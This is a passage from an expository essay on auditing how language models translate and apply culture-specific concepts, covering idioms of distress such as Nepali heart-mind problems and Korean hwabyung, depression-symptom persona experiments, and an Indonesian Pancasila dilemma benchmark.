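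The auditor should then read the failures. In the invented example, both raters failed seven answers. Suppose five of these treated *xinku le* as praise for a good result and two were confused. Only the five suggest that an English concept has replaced the Chinese one. *ELR-1000* (2025), a study of translated recipes from indigenous communities in India, contains real examples of both kinds of error. Gemini turned star fruit into bamboo shoot, which is just a mistake. It also added chopping boards, which people in these kitchens almost never use.

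A multiple-choice question can help to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), models choose the best of four translations of a culture-specific term in context. If a model picks the right one but doesn't use it in its own translations, it has the knowledge but fails to apply it.

The test also needs two controls. The auditor should run the same tasks on a Mandarin term with an uncontroversial English equivalent, since a model that fails those too may just be bad at Mandarin or at the tasks. Native speakers who didn't help write the questions should also take the test. The auditor should repeat the runs and vary the wording, for the same reasons as in a values survey.

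### A concept as a cloud of uses

Hsieh and Lian try to define mathematically what it means for a concept to keep its meaning in translation. They use contextual embeddings, which are the separate vectors a language model computes for a word in each sentence where it appears. The vectors for all the recorded uses of the Chinese phrase *xinku le* form its *usage cloud*, Φ<sub>A</sub>, and those for "good job" form another, Φ<sub>B</sub>. A translation is a map τ that sends each Chinese use to an English one.

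The map has *lexical faithfulness* if it makes the centers of the clouds match to within a tolerance ε:

$$\lVert \tau(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here μ is the average of all the vectors in a cloud. The map has *structural faithfulness* if neighborhoods survive, meaning that uses which were close to each other stay close and distant ones stay distant:

$$\frac{1}{|\Phi_A|}\sum_{v \in \Phi_A}\bigl|\operatorname{rank}_k(v;\Phi_A) - \operatorname{rank}_k(\tau(v);\tau(\Phi_A))\bigr| < \delta$$

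The formula compares neighbors' ranks before and after translation and averages the changes. Ranks work better than raw distances because embeddings tend to crowd together for reasons unrelated to meaning.

A map can match the centers of two concepts without preserving the distances between their uses. In an invented example on a single line, the superior's use of *xinku le* is at −4, the peers' use at −1, the service use at 1 and the ironic use at 4, so their center is 0. If "good job" is also at 0 and the map sends all four uses there, the centers match perfectly. But the superior's use was 3 units from the peers' use and 8 from the ironic one, and now all the distances are zero, so the translation has lost every distinction between the uses.

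Hsieh and Lian call a pair of concepts *unalignable* if even the best possible map breaks at least one of the two tolerances:

$$\inf_{\tau}\,\max\left\{\frac{\text{lexical violation}(\tau)}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{\text{structural violation}(\tau)}{\delta}\right\} > 1$$

They expect this where one language marks social distinctions that the other lacks, where a word's meaning has shifted over time, as with *qing*, and where the two languages divide a field differently.

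The definition depends on which maps are allowed. If a map could send a use to any point in the space, a researcher could shift all the Chinese uses together until their center matched the English center. That would satisfy both conditions for any pair of words, so no pair would be unalignable. The map must therefore send each use to a recorded use of the English term, which makes the result depend on which English sentences the researcher collected. The result also depends on the model that computes the embeddings, as Hsieh and Lian acknowledge. A finding that two concepts are unalignable would therefore describe how one model represents them and could not by itself establish a fact about Chinese and English.

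### What Hsieh and Lian measured

The claim about *xinku le* is an argument from how people use the phrase, and the drawing that compares its cloud with that of "good job" uses synthetic data. Hsieh and Lian also propose new measures for others to use. One is *cycle-consistency*, which translates a set of sentences out and back and compares the distances between their embeddings before and after:

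$$CC = 1 - \rho$$

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Despite the name, 0 is the best score. Since the embeddings also reflect the rest of each sentence, a model might score well even if it had lost the key phrase's distinct meaning.

Their evidence from translation comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In a single run, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences per language between English and some 200 languages and scripts. It returned nothing 73 times when translating out of English and 7 times when translating into it. In separate analyses, language family and the amount of data available for a language each predicted translation quality, but script did not.

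Hsieh and Lian take this as a sign that the structure of a language matters as well as the model's exposure to it. But Lian and colleagues attributed the missing translations to scarce training data and called their results preliminary. They analyzed language family and amount of data separately, so family may predict quality only because whole families of languages have little text online.

Low scores in this experiment can't show that structure was lost. The sentences came from Wikimedia projects and were not chosen for culturally loaded terms. The scoring program compared characters with a single reference translation, and Hsieh and Lian themselves argue that such scoring can't detect a loss of structure.

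The paper's own experiment fine-tuned nine models to translate between Chinese and Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, but didn't test any concept. Restricting part of the training to internal units that respond specifically to Yami worked no better than restricting it to randomly chosen units. The models' internal activity grouped Yami with related languages, but also with unrelated ones that have little text online.

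Scarce data could therefore still explain everything they measured. Hsieh and Lian suggest a prediction that could help test this. English and Mandarin both have abundant data, so if models translate informal Mandarin worse than formal Mandarin, scarcity is an unlikely cause. But slang and typing errors could also make informal text harder to translate. A cleaner test would compare *xinku le* with equally common Mandarin phrases that have one plain use.

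### Whether paraphrase solves the problem

Hsieh and Lian's definition compares one term with one proposed equivalent, so a paragraph of explanation doesn't count as an equivalent. They don't claim that translation is impossible in general, and a translator who uses enough words might be able to convey any concept. The table of four uses explains *xinku le* in English, and Kleinman explained neurasthenia to American readers at book length. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has gone further and tried to define words from many languages using a small set of simple concepts that she holds to be universal.

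The objection is largely right, and it should change how an auditor scores answers. A model that leaves *xinku le* in Mandarin and adds a good explanation has kept the concept and should pass. Some scoring rules would penalize that answer. The Urdu raters, for example, gave higher marks for "cultural equivalence" to a translation that felt like a natural English idiom than to one that read like an explanation. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) has a better rule. Its grader checks the translation against a written explanation of the term and must not deduct marks for wording that differs from the reference. Hsieh and Lian also recommend accepting "no faithful gloss" as an answer.

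Paraphrase has limits. In *ELR-1000*, every model translated better when the prompt included background information, but Gemini still added the chopping boards. A paraphrase can also explain what a phrase does without having the same effect. For example, saying a sentence about effort and obligation to a courier does not convey the small courtesy of *xinku le*.

Often there is also no room for an explanation. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) has raters judge translations as lines in a film, which can't include footnotes. A diagnosis field on a hospital form has the same limit. If a model has to enter one English term there for a patient with *shenjing shuairuo*, the next reader will see only "neurasthenia" or "depression", even if the model could have explained the difference.

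## Testing clinical categories: depression and other forms of distress

*Shenjing shuairuo* is one of many *idioms of distress*, which are culturally shared ways of experiencing and expressing suffering. An idiom can be a word, a phrase or a bodily complaint, and it may not match any psychiatric diagnosis. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of trauma in Namibia, contrasts idioms with disorders, which psychiatrists define in technical terms meant to be free of personal and social context. An idiom supplies that context. English has such idioms too. Someone who says "my nerves are shot" is asking for patience and doesn't mean that their nerves are damaged.

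In DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American manual, a *cultural concept of distress* can be an idiom, a syndrome (symptoms that tend to occur together in a particular group) or an explanation (the cause people give for their suffering). One term can be all three. The manual's example is "depression", which can name a disorder, a mood ("I feel depressed") or a cause, much as people use "stress". The manual's glossary lists nine concepts, including *shenjing shuairuo*.

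DSM-5 also contains the Cultural Formulation Interview, 16 questions about how patients describe their problem, what they think caused it and where they have looked for help. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *CompAIssionate Other* that the interview aims to draw out a person's own understanding instead of imposing one. But the manual prints the interview separately from the diagnostic criteria, and a clinician can diagnose major depressive disorder without asking any of the questions. A language model could likewise name a disorder without asking such questions. To test this, an auditor can give the model a patient's opening complaint and check whether it asks what the patient means by their term for the problem before it names a disorder.

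### Heart-mind problems in Nepal

Nepali speakers distinguish the *man* (heart-mind) from the *dimaag* (brain-mind). Emotions and memories belong to the heart-mind, and heart-mind problems (*manko samasya*) are common and carry little shame. The brain-mind governs reasoning and proper behavior, and people may regard someone with a severe brain-mind problem as mad. *A cross-cultural interpersonal model of adolescent depression* lists both among five parts of the self in Nepali psychology, along with the body, the spirit and *ijjat* (social status).

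Data from *Detection of depression in low resource settings* (Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues, 2016) can be used to check whether heart-mind problems correspond to depression, the obvious diagnosis to map them to. The researchers asked 125 patients at rural clinics in southern Nepal whether they had had heart-mind problems in the past two weeks. Trained counselors then gave every patient a standard diagnostic interview for depression.

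| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported heart-mind problems | 16 | 79 | 95 |
| Did not report them | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 17 | 108 | 125 |

The match works in only one direction:

$$P(\text{idiom} \mid \text{depression}) = \frac{16}{17} = 0.94 \qquad P(\text{depression} \mid \text{idiom}) = \frac{16}{95} = 0.17$$

Nearly everyone with depression reported heart-mind problems, but only about one in six people with heart-mind problems had depression. A model that wrote "depression" whenever a patient mentioned the heart-mind would have mislabeled 79 people. Nepal is an extreme case. Kohrt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies that compared local idioms with depression assessments. In it, 41 percent of people who reported the idiom had depression, so translating the idiom as "depression" would still be wrong more often than right.

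The stigmatized term predicted depression better. Of the 12 patients who reported brain-mind problems, 8 had depression. But 12 patients is a small sample, and perhaps only people in serious distress admit to such problems.

Mapping the idiom to depression also changes its social meaning. The Nepali term for mental illness, *maanasik rog*, usually suggests psychosis and is highly stigmatizing. If a model records *manko samasya* as "depression" and another program translates that for the family as *maanasik rog*, the patient would have reason to hide a complaint that most patients at these clinics had. Therapists in Nepal deliberately avoid this association. *Culturally and developmentally adapting group interpersonal therapy for adolescents with depression* describes a program that presented sadness and worry to teenagers as one type of heart-mind problem.

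Nepalis disagree about how to talk about distress. When Kohrt and colleagues translated the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, a focus group of high-caste men objected to its question about suicide, saying that only mad people have such thoughts. Women, and men from lower castes and ethnic minorities, said it was important to ask. An auditor who recruited only the high-caste men as native experts would have left the question out.

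Many people in these groups also used the English word "tension" for stress and mild distress. A researcher who sorted terms by language would class the word as English, although its meaning here is local.

### Hwabyung and kufungisisa

The Korean term *hwabyung* means "fire disease" or "anger disorder". *Clinical Correlates of Hwa-Byung and a Proposal for a New Anger Disorder* (Min, 2008) describes a 49-year-old woman who had been angry for 15 years, since she learned that her husband had lied before their marriage about his education and money. Her mother-in-law lived with them and treated her unfairly. She felt heat that she had to cool with a fan, something pushing up in her chest, and a stuffiness that she relieved by sighing. She had recently begun to beat her husband and throw things at her children. She said she did not feel depressed and had never thought about suicide. She diagnosed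 herself with hwabyung from accumulated anger.

Psychiatrists have often likened hwabyung to depression, and the two overlap heavily. For *Diagnostic Performance and Utility of the Hwabyung Comprehensive Test* (2026), Yoon, Park and colleagues interviewed people with anger, chest tightness and similar complaints at a Seoul hospital. Of the 100 they diagnosed with hwabyung, 38 also had major depressive disorder and 31 had recurrent depressive disorder. At least 31 had neither, and 11 had no psychiatric disorder apart from hwabyung. "Depression" would therefore be wrong for at least three in ten of these patients and incomplete for the rest.

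Calling hwabyung "depression" leaves out the anger and the sense of injustice behind it. Min, Suh and Song (2009), in *Symptoms to Use for Diagnostic Criteria of Hwa-Byung, an Anger Syndrome*, studied 89 patients who said they had hwabyung and also had a standard diagnosis. Feelings of unfairness and subjective anger were associated with higher anger scores, but not with depressed mood. A model that instead used an anger diagnosis from the American manual, the DSM-5, would also misrepresent hwabyung. *How Suppressed Anger Can Become an Illness* explains that the closest DSM-5 diagnoses mainly concern aggressive outbursts, whereas the criteria for hwabyung concern an inner experience.

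The evidence for hwabyung as a separate disorder is less clear. Yoon and colleagues used a questionnaire about physical symptoms to try to distinguish it from other psychiatric conditions. At the best cutoff, the questionnaire correctly classified 83 percent of patients with other conditions but only 54 percent of those with hwabyung. Korean researchers also see hwabyung as relevant beyond Korea. Min wants the international manuals to include a new anger disorder based partly on it, while Yoon and colleagues regard hwabyung as a culturally shaped expression of processes that occur everywhere. A model that calls hwabyung a folk belief is wrong about Korean medicine, because the condition has its own code in Korea's classification of diseases, and *Biopsychological pattern underlying the psychosomatic symptoms of patients with Hwabyung* reports 11,587 patients in 2022.

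*Kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much", is a Shona term from Zimbabwe listed in DSM-5's glossary. It is hard to translate partly because people use it for both a symptom and a cause of illness. *Kufungisisa (thinking too much)* (1995) found that patients and those caring for them connected it with mental, social and spiritual distress. It was strongly related to non-psychotic mental illness in general, but not specifically to depression or anxiety. The paper suggests "feeling stressed" as the nearest equivalent.

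The link to depression has some basis. *Defeating depression in the developing world* reports that thinking too much was a prominent complaint among depressed patients in Harare. But as with the heart-mind, even if many depressed people use the term, most people who use it may not be depressed.

A model could also omit the complaint. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* points out that repetitive negative thinking is not among the symptoms of depression in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification. A program that filled in a checklist from the patient's words might therefore have nowhere to record the main complaint. But treating it as a symptom can mislead too. *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa* found that using a similar expression lets other people know something is wrong and prompts them to help, and it cautions against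 assuming that the speaker is ill.

### Fourteen symptoms and six nationalities

The most detailed test of how models link depression with culture doesn't use idioms. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai and colleagues asked whether models reproduce a pattern from clinical research, in which patients in East Asia report more bodily symptoms and Western patients more emotional ones. The experiment worked as follows:

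1. They told the model that it was a person with depression from one of six countries. The United States, Canada and Australia counted as Western, and Japan, China and India as Eastern.
2. They gave it 14 symptoms and asked it to select one, three or five that it was experiencing. Five of the 14 were *somatic*, or bodily: tiredness, disturbed sleep, changes in weight or appetite, agitation, and genitourinary symptoms. The other nine were psychological.
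3. They used two instructions. One gave only the nationality, and the other also told the model to pay close attention to its cultural background.
4. They ran each prompt 100 times in English. For the Eastern personas, they repeated the test in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi.

The analysis covered GPT-4o and four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A sixth model, MentaLLaMA, was built for mental health but failed to give usable answers.

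A model choosing at random would pick a somatic symptom 5/14 of the time, or 0.357. The measure of *cultural alignment* is the difference between the two groups of personas:

$$A = P(\text{somatic} \mid \text{Eastern}) - P(\text{somatic} \mid \text{Western})$$

A positive *A* matches the clinical pattern. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose one symptom and consider its persona's culture, 73 percent of its choices for Eastern personas were somatic, compared with 38 percent for Western ones, so *A* = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. With prompts in the local languages, the Eastern figure fell to 51 percent and *A* to 0.13. The table gives this case and four others.

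| Model and task | Western, English | Eastern, English | *A*, English | Eastern, local language | *A*, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one symptom, told to consider culture | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Llama, one symptom, told to consider culture | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| Qwen, three symptoms, told to consider culture | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
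| Gemma, five symptoms, nationality only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek, five symptoms, nationality only | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The test covered 30 settings, combining five models, three numbers of symptoms and two instructions. In English, the results matched the clinical pattern in only three. Of the other 27, 12 had identical published figures for Eastern and Western personas, and 13 had figures that differed by 0.05 or less. Nationality therefore mostly had little or no effect on the results, rather than reversing the clinical pattern.

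Prompts in the local languages raised *A* in 15 of the 30 settings. The overall effect was not significant (p = 0.90, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant), because large falls in other settings canceled the gains. DeepSeek was the only model that improved significantly. However, the published figures also show that about 15 settings matched the clinical pattern with these prompts, up from three.

 

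That comparison is flawed because the Western personas still answered in English. A model might choose more bodily symptoms in Chinese whatever the persona's nationality. The researchers would have needed an American persona answering in Chinese to separate the effect of language from that of nationality.

The models ranked the symptoms of depression in largely the same order across cultures. In English, tiredness and depressed mood came first, each at about 60 percent of the highest possible rate, followed by loss of interest at 39 percent. Models almost never chose suicidal thoughts, possibly because of safety training. In the local languages, the top two stayed the same, but anger and irritability overtook loss of interest. Answers for a person with no stated nationality were about equally close to those for both groups. The models therefore gave a single picture of depression, but the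 results don't show that this picture was Western, especially since tiredness, a bodily symptom, ranked at the top.

### What the symptom list rules out

Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that they took their 14 symptoms from DSM-5. The list omits headache, dizziness, heat in the chest and thinking too much, so a model playing Mrs. Lin, the teacher from Hunan, could not have chosen the headaches that brought her to a doctor. They also state in the prompt that the person has depression, so the test cannot detect a model that mislabels another form of distress as depression.

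The clinical pattern is disputed. In 2008, Ryder and colleagues compared Chinese and Canadian patients and found more somatic symptoms among the Chinese in interviews and in patients' own accounts of their problems, but not on a questionnaire. Choosing from a list is more like filling in a questionnaire, so a model that showed no difference may have been closer to the evidence than its score indicates. The supporting studies also cover a narrow range of people, including Malaysian Chinese patients, Japanese college women and, for India, psychiatrists who gave their opinions on which symptoms matter.

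Sakai and colleagues suggest that chatbots could emphasize somatic symptoms for users from Eastern countries. That seems unwise. Even if average symptoms differ between countries, a woman in Osaka who says she is sad should not have to answer questions about her appetite first because of where she lives.

Broader psychiatric tests have the same limitation. *PsychiatryBench*, the test drawn largely from American textbooks, contains 5,188 items in 11 types of task, including diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. A model's score depends largely on how closely its answers resemble the textbook's. If the textbook diagnosis is depression, a model that answers hwabyung will presumably lose marks, however good its reasons. The benchmark also doesn't systematically test whether a model can combine a patient's biological, psychological and social circumstances into one account, where a clinician would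 normally discuss an idiom of distress.

Clinical data for building better tests is scarce in many places. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) lists 89 datasets, of which 37 come from the United States and 17 from China alone. None comes from Africa, India or Nepal, and the two from Pakistan contain video, not text. Data from more countries would not necessarily add more categories, since the Chinese datasets are labeled mainly by standard disorders such as depression and schizophrenia.

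### Mapping Indian expressions to diagnoses

Kandala and colleagues propose recording how local expressions relate to diagnoses. They use an *ontology*, which in computing means a structured map of terms and the relations between them. It contains expressions of distress in Hindi, Kannada and Marathi, and clinical concepts from DSM-5 and ICD-11. It links expressions to related ones in the same language, to equivalents in the other languages, and to clinical concepts.

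A language model would suggest the links and give reasons for them. Native speakers would then check usage, clinicians medical relevance, and anthropologists cultural meaning. If they still disagreed after discussion, the ontology would keep both interpretations. It could also keep expressions with no clinical equivalent. These rules are sensible because they let a program record unsettled questions.

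The proposal includes no test results and has two weaknesses. Reviewers may overlook a meaning the model never suggested, so the model's skew could shape the map. The confidence score for each link combines the model's estimate with the reviewers' agreement, but neither measures how often the link holds among patients. The Nepali figures suggest that each link needs two numbers, one for each direction. A map would show "most depressed patients report heart-mind problems" and "most people with heart-mind problems are depressed" as the same link, but only the first was true at those clinics.

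### When a model sees too much culture

A model can also make the opposite mistake of attributing distress to a person's background when the person has not. Goel and colleagues tested this with 1,307 English social media posts about distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, none of which mentioned the writer's identity. They added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of each post and compared six models' replies with and without it.

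Models recognized suicide risk and offered crisis resources at nearly the same rates for marginalized and majority identities. But some explained the writer's distress differently depending on the identity. On the self-harm posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7 percent of replies for marginalized identities, including 34 percent for immigrants, and 0.3 percent for majority ones. One reply replaced the writer's "financial worries" with "your immigration status".

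These replies were otherwise sympathetic, which makes the error harder to notice. Goel and colleagues call it *compassionate othering*, a term from research on how medical students described refugee patients. Discrimination does cause distress, so an attribution that the post doesn't support could still be true. The post gave no way to check this, but the reply could have included a question about it.

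The effect varied greatly between models. Phi-4-mini almost never made such attributions, and GPT-4o mini made few. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, labeled the replies, and its labels agreed with a researcher's in 49 of 50 checked cases. The posts were in English and the identities reflected American society, so the rates may not apply to someone writing in Nepali.

Instructions written with a clinician reduced attributions to below 1 percent across the models, but the models then mentioned identity less overall. An auditor who corrects one mistake should therefore check that the model hasn't started making the opposite one. For example, a model that has learned to look for hwabyung may start to see it in Koreans who are simply angry.

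### Whether a foreign diagnosis helps the patient

A diagnosis that fits badly can still lead to treatment that works, as it did for many of Kleinman's patients in Hunan. Missing a treatable illness is also a serious harm. *Recognition of depression by nurses in primary healthcare in Zimbabwe* reports screening results for 200 patients at four clinics. Six percent screened positive for depression on the PHQ-9, and 22 percent screened positive for depression, anxiety or both on a Shona questionnaire. The nurses had identified none of these patients. In such a clinic, a model that suggested depression too readily might do more good than one that never raised it.

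The psychiatrist Derek Summerfield argues in *How scientifically valid is the knowledge base of global mental health?* (2008) that doctors cannot routinely apply Western definitions and solutions in developing countries. Trials in Uganda and India count against a strict version of this view. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* includes talking therapies that succeeded there with participants who qualified through a DSM-IV diagnosis or a high PHQ-9 score.

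But effective treatment doesn't always need a standard diagnosis. In Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench program, lay health workers teach problem-solving on benches outside clinics, and patients qualify by their score on the Shona questionnaire. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* reports a randomized trial in which, after six months, participants had improved more on the Shona questionnaire and on separate measures of depression and anxiety than patients who received enhanced usual care. It also lists a later trial among people with HIV that found no such benefit after 12 months. None of these trials compared selecting patients by questionnaire score with selecting them by standard diagnosis, so they can't show which is better.

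A wrong diagnosis can itself cause harm. Kohrt and colleagues note that antidepressants can increase the risk of suicidal behavior in younger adults and of stomach or intestinal bleeding in older ones. Even their carefully translated PHQ-9 flagged 38 of the 125 patients at its usual cutoff, and 22 of those did not have depression. The error rate is roughly the same in rich countries, but a clinic with few staff is less able to catch the mistakes with a second interview. *Communication about distress and well-being* also warns that a mismatch in terms can discourage people from seeing a professional at all.

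The Nepali study offers a way to use both kinds of category. A health worker first asks about heart-mind problems, then whether they interfere with daily life, and gives the PHQ-9 only to patients who answer yes to both. Of the 125 patients, 59 would have needed the questionnaire. The procedure would have found 15 of the 17 people with depression and wrongly flagged 18 others, compared with 16 found and 22 wrongly flagged when everyone takes the PHQ-9. *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019) reviewed 29 papers and found no consensus on how to include idioms.

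A language model could follow the same order by keeping the patient's word, asking what it means and how the distress affects daily life, and only then considering a diagnosis. This answers most of the objection about treatment, because a clinician can keep the patient's word and still use the standard diagnosis. It would not settle whether Min's patient needed an antidepressant, help with the violence at home, or a different arrangement with her mother-in-law.

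Sakai and colleagues used invented personas, and Goel and colleagues used altered posts, so neither study shows what happens to a patient when a model gets the category wrong. An auditor could get closer to showing this by repeating the Nepali design with a model added. Patients would describe their problem in their own words, the model would propose a diagnosis or a further question, and clinicians who had not seen its answer would interview the same patients. The auditor should report missed depression and false diagnoses separately, since a model can reduce one by increasing the other. Local clinicians and former patients should also judge whether the model's record preserved what the patient said, which the diagnostic interview cannot measure.

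## Testing political and social categories

A clinician can check whether a model's label fits a patient by interviewing them. There is no comparable standard check for how a model uses words such as "shame", "education" and "democracy", and people who use these words every day disagree about what they cover. The result of a test therefore depends heavily on who decides what a good answer is, whether an anthropologist, a few citizens or a government.

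### *Malu* in a definition and in a story

Translators usually render the Indonesian word *malu* as "shame" or "embarrassment". A person may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or because a relative has behaved badly. Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which Indonesians cultivate and which regulates their behavior. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about malu and other Indonesian concepts in both English and Indonesian (*AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, 2026).

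The models mentioned the social side of malu when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three treated it as a private emotion when a scenario simply used the word. One typical answer called it a normal reaction that a person could manage through self-reflection and by building confidence. A test of a single concept should look for this pattern, in which models can state a meaning but do not apply it.

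Barkin's other examples are weaker. The models' answers about *pendidikan* ("education") focused on personal autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work, and mostly left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian schooling has long emphasized. But Indonesia's curriculum of the early 2020s listed independence and critical reasoning among the qualities of a good student, alongside faith and *gotong royong* (communal mutual help). Barkin also asked the models about *gotong royong* but reports no result for it.

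The advice about family life comes from a conversation that prompted the research but was not part of it. A friend had asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. ChatGPT recommended putting one's own preferences first, speaking directly, and considering a break with relatives who did not respect one's boundaries.

Barkin calls the persistence of a Western worldview when a model switches language *epistemological persistence*. The full study, *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*, appeared in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*. In an article from the University of Puget Sound, Barkin, who teaches there, predicts that AI will speak in "a predominantly elite, secular, and American voice".

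An interpretive study by one scholar can show that a failure occurs and explain why it is one. Someone who knows Indonesia well could see what was missing from the answer about building confidence, which a scoring program would probably have passed. Such a study can't show how often the failure occurs. Barkin's newspaper account gives neither the number of prompts nor the model versions, and mentions no second reader who judged the answers independently. It also doesn't compare the models with Indonesians, who use malu for ordinary shyness too. An Indonesian teacher might well tell a shy student to build some confidence.

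The cause is also uncertain. Barkin blames mostly English training data and says that models reason internally in English, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Post-training could produce the same advice if the people who rate answers prefer the language of therapy.

### A left-right scale and Pancasila

Political terms are also difficult because people use them to take sides. "Liberalism" became prominent through British and American thinkers. In the United States it now refers to one side of party politics, while in much of Europe it suggests free markets. Critics in many Asian countries associate it with neglect of family duty and national unity.

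In early 2023, ChatGPT defined liberalism the same way whether the question was in English, Chinese or Vietnamese. The version in Microsoft's Bing composed its answers from websites in the language of the question. In English, it defined liberalism as a political and moral philosophy, in Chinese as an ideology that limits government power, and in Vietnamese as one that opposes state intervention in personal and economic life. It described Buddhism as a religion and a philosophy in English but as an atheist religion in Thai.

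The uniform answer hid the disagreement, and the varying answers showed each group of readers only its own side. At the time, Google's top English results for liberalism contained little criticism of it, while the results in nearly every Asian language tested included at least one page that used "neoliberalism" as a term of abuse. Both products have changed since, but many current chatbots also search the web and could likewise show readers only their own side. An auditor can check for both faults by asking about a term in several languages and noting whether any answer mentions that people elsewhere use it differently.

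Many tests of a model's politics skip definitions and ask the model to agree or disagree with a list of statements. They then place it on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. These axes suit the party systems they came from, but they sort some traditions badly, such as Indonesia's state philosophy, Pancasila. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) lists its five principles as belief in the one and only God, just and civilized humanity, the unity of Indonesia, democracy guided by wisdom, and social justice for all. The full wording of the fourth principle refers to *musyawarah*, deliberation in which people talk until they reach a decision everyone can accept.

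Suppose an invented questionnaire contains four statements:

- Belief in God should be a founding principle of the state.
- National unity should come before the demands of the regions.
- An assembly should keep talking until everyone can accept the result, and not outvote a minority.
- The state should narrow the gap between rich and poor.

A supporter of Pancasila could agree with all four. A typical two-axis test would count the first two answers as authoritarian and the last as left-wing. The third has no obvious place, since deliberation can protect a minority or pressure it into silence. The test would place the supporter among left-wing authoritarians, at the same point as a European who wants an official church, a strong central government and a generous welfare state.

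Yet Indonesia's founders settled on the first principle partly to avoid an official religion. In August 1945 they removed a clause that would have obliged Muslims to follow Islamic law, so that Christians and others could accept the constitution. Belief in God without a named religion was the pluralist option in that dispute, but on the scale it counts as a step toward compulsion.

The label "authoritarian" does have some basis. Pancasila's first principle excludes atheists, and in the 1980s President Suharto's government required all social organizations to adopt Pancasila as their sole ideological basis. But democratic reformers appealed to the same five principles after he fell in 1998. Both the government and the reformers would have agreed with the statements, so a position on the two axes can't show what they disagreed about.

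### Five Indonesians per dilemma

Supryadi and colleagues used the five principles to organize a benchmark of 1,834 questions. They built it as follows:

1. They collected 279,362 headlines that Kompas, a major Indonesian news site, published in 2024. Removing similar ones left 9,155.
2. GPT-4o picked out 2,075 headlines that suggested a dilemma. It then turned each article into a scenario, a question and four possible decisions, none of them officially correct, and assigned each question to one of the five principles.
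3. Two native speakers, both doctoral students, checked the questions. They accepted 1,713, asked for changes to 121 and rejected 241.
4. The team recruited 185 Indonesians to answer the questions in sets of about 50, so that five people judged each one.

A model's score on a question is the share of the five respondents who chose the same option as the model. In an invented example, a village head must decide whether a small congregation may worship in a private house after the neighbors object. Three respondents choose mediation, one chooses to allow the services, and one chooses to ban them. A model would score 0.6 for mediation, 0.2 for either of the other two, and 0 for the fourth option, which nobody chose. Respondents disagreed so often that a model that always picked the most popular option would average only 0.616. Random guessing would average 0.25.

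GPT-5.4 had the best average of the 50 models, 0.515, and many other large models scored around 0.50. Supryadi and colleagues describe these scores as "substantial misalignment with Indonesian public preferences". Their abstract gives every model's score as below 0.5, which contradicts their detailed results.

That conclusion is too strong, because no ordinary respondent would score 0.616 either. The benchmark reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and it averages about 0.19. If respondents chose the four options about equally often, chance agreement is 0.25, and the probability that two respondents gave the same answer is

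$$P = 0.25 + 0.19 \times (1 - 0.25) \approx 0.39$$

The probability would be higher if some options were more popular than others, but with five respondents per question, it could not exceed 0.49 given the 0.616 figure. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with the respondents more often than they agreed with one another.

The scores are poor evidence that GPT-5.4 misunderstands Indonesian values, but they don't prove that it understands Indonesia either. Anything that tends to pick the most popular option will outscore an individual with opinions of their own, and it will never represent the minority.

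Supryadi and colleagues also report that models did worst on religion and unity, and suggest that these values depend more on local context than democracy or humanity do. Only 92 questions concern religion, though, and they describe GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 as strong on those questions. Respondents agreed least about the unity questions, which probably lowers the highest possible score on them.

Telling a model to answer as an Indonesian guided by Pancasila had mixed effects. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.515 to 0.503, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.425 to 0.504. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with values. Models had only eight tokens to answer, and one small Qwen model scored 0.012 without the instruction, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing. It must usually have failed to produce a usable letter, and the same problem could have lowered Gemini's initial score.

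Supryadi and colleagues suspect that the instruction lowered scores in some cases because the models understand Pancasila poorly. Another possible explanation is that the respondents weren't thinking about state doctrine when they chose. If so, an official doctrine may not be a fair stand-in for a culture.

Pancasila has some merit as a framework, since Indonesians learn it at school and politicians of many kinds use its vocabulary. But it sets out what the state wants its citizens to share, and it leaves out much of what exists in a country with more than 700 languages. The benchmark mostly uses the doctrine to sort questions into categories. The questions ask what someone should do, not whether a choice agrees with Pancasila, so a model could get the maximum score even if its training data never mentioned the five principles. Asking citizens is a better way to study Indonesian opinion than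 grading against doctrine, but the benchmark's name is misleading because it doesn't test models on Pancasila.

The benchmark may also contain Western categories. GPT-4o wrote the answer options, and the researchers had a smaller version of the model sort those options using an American scheme of conflict styles: competing, accommodating, avoiding, collaborating and compromising. If Indonesians have a way of settling a dispute that was missing from the options, respondents could not choose it. The test of depression symptoms had the same limitation, because its list came from the American manual.

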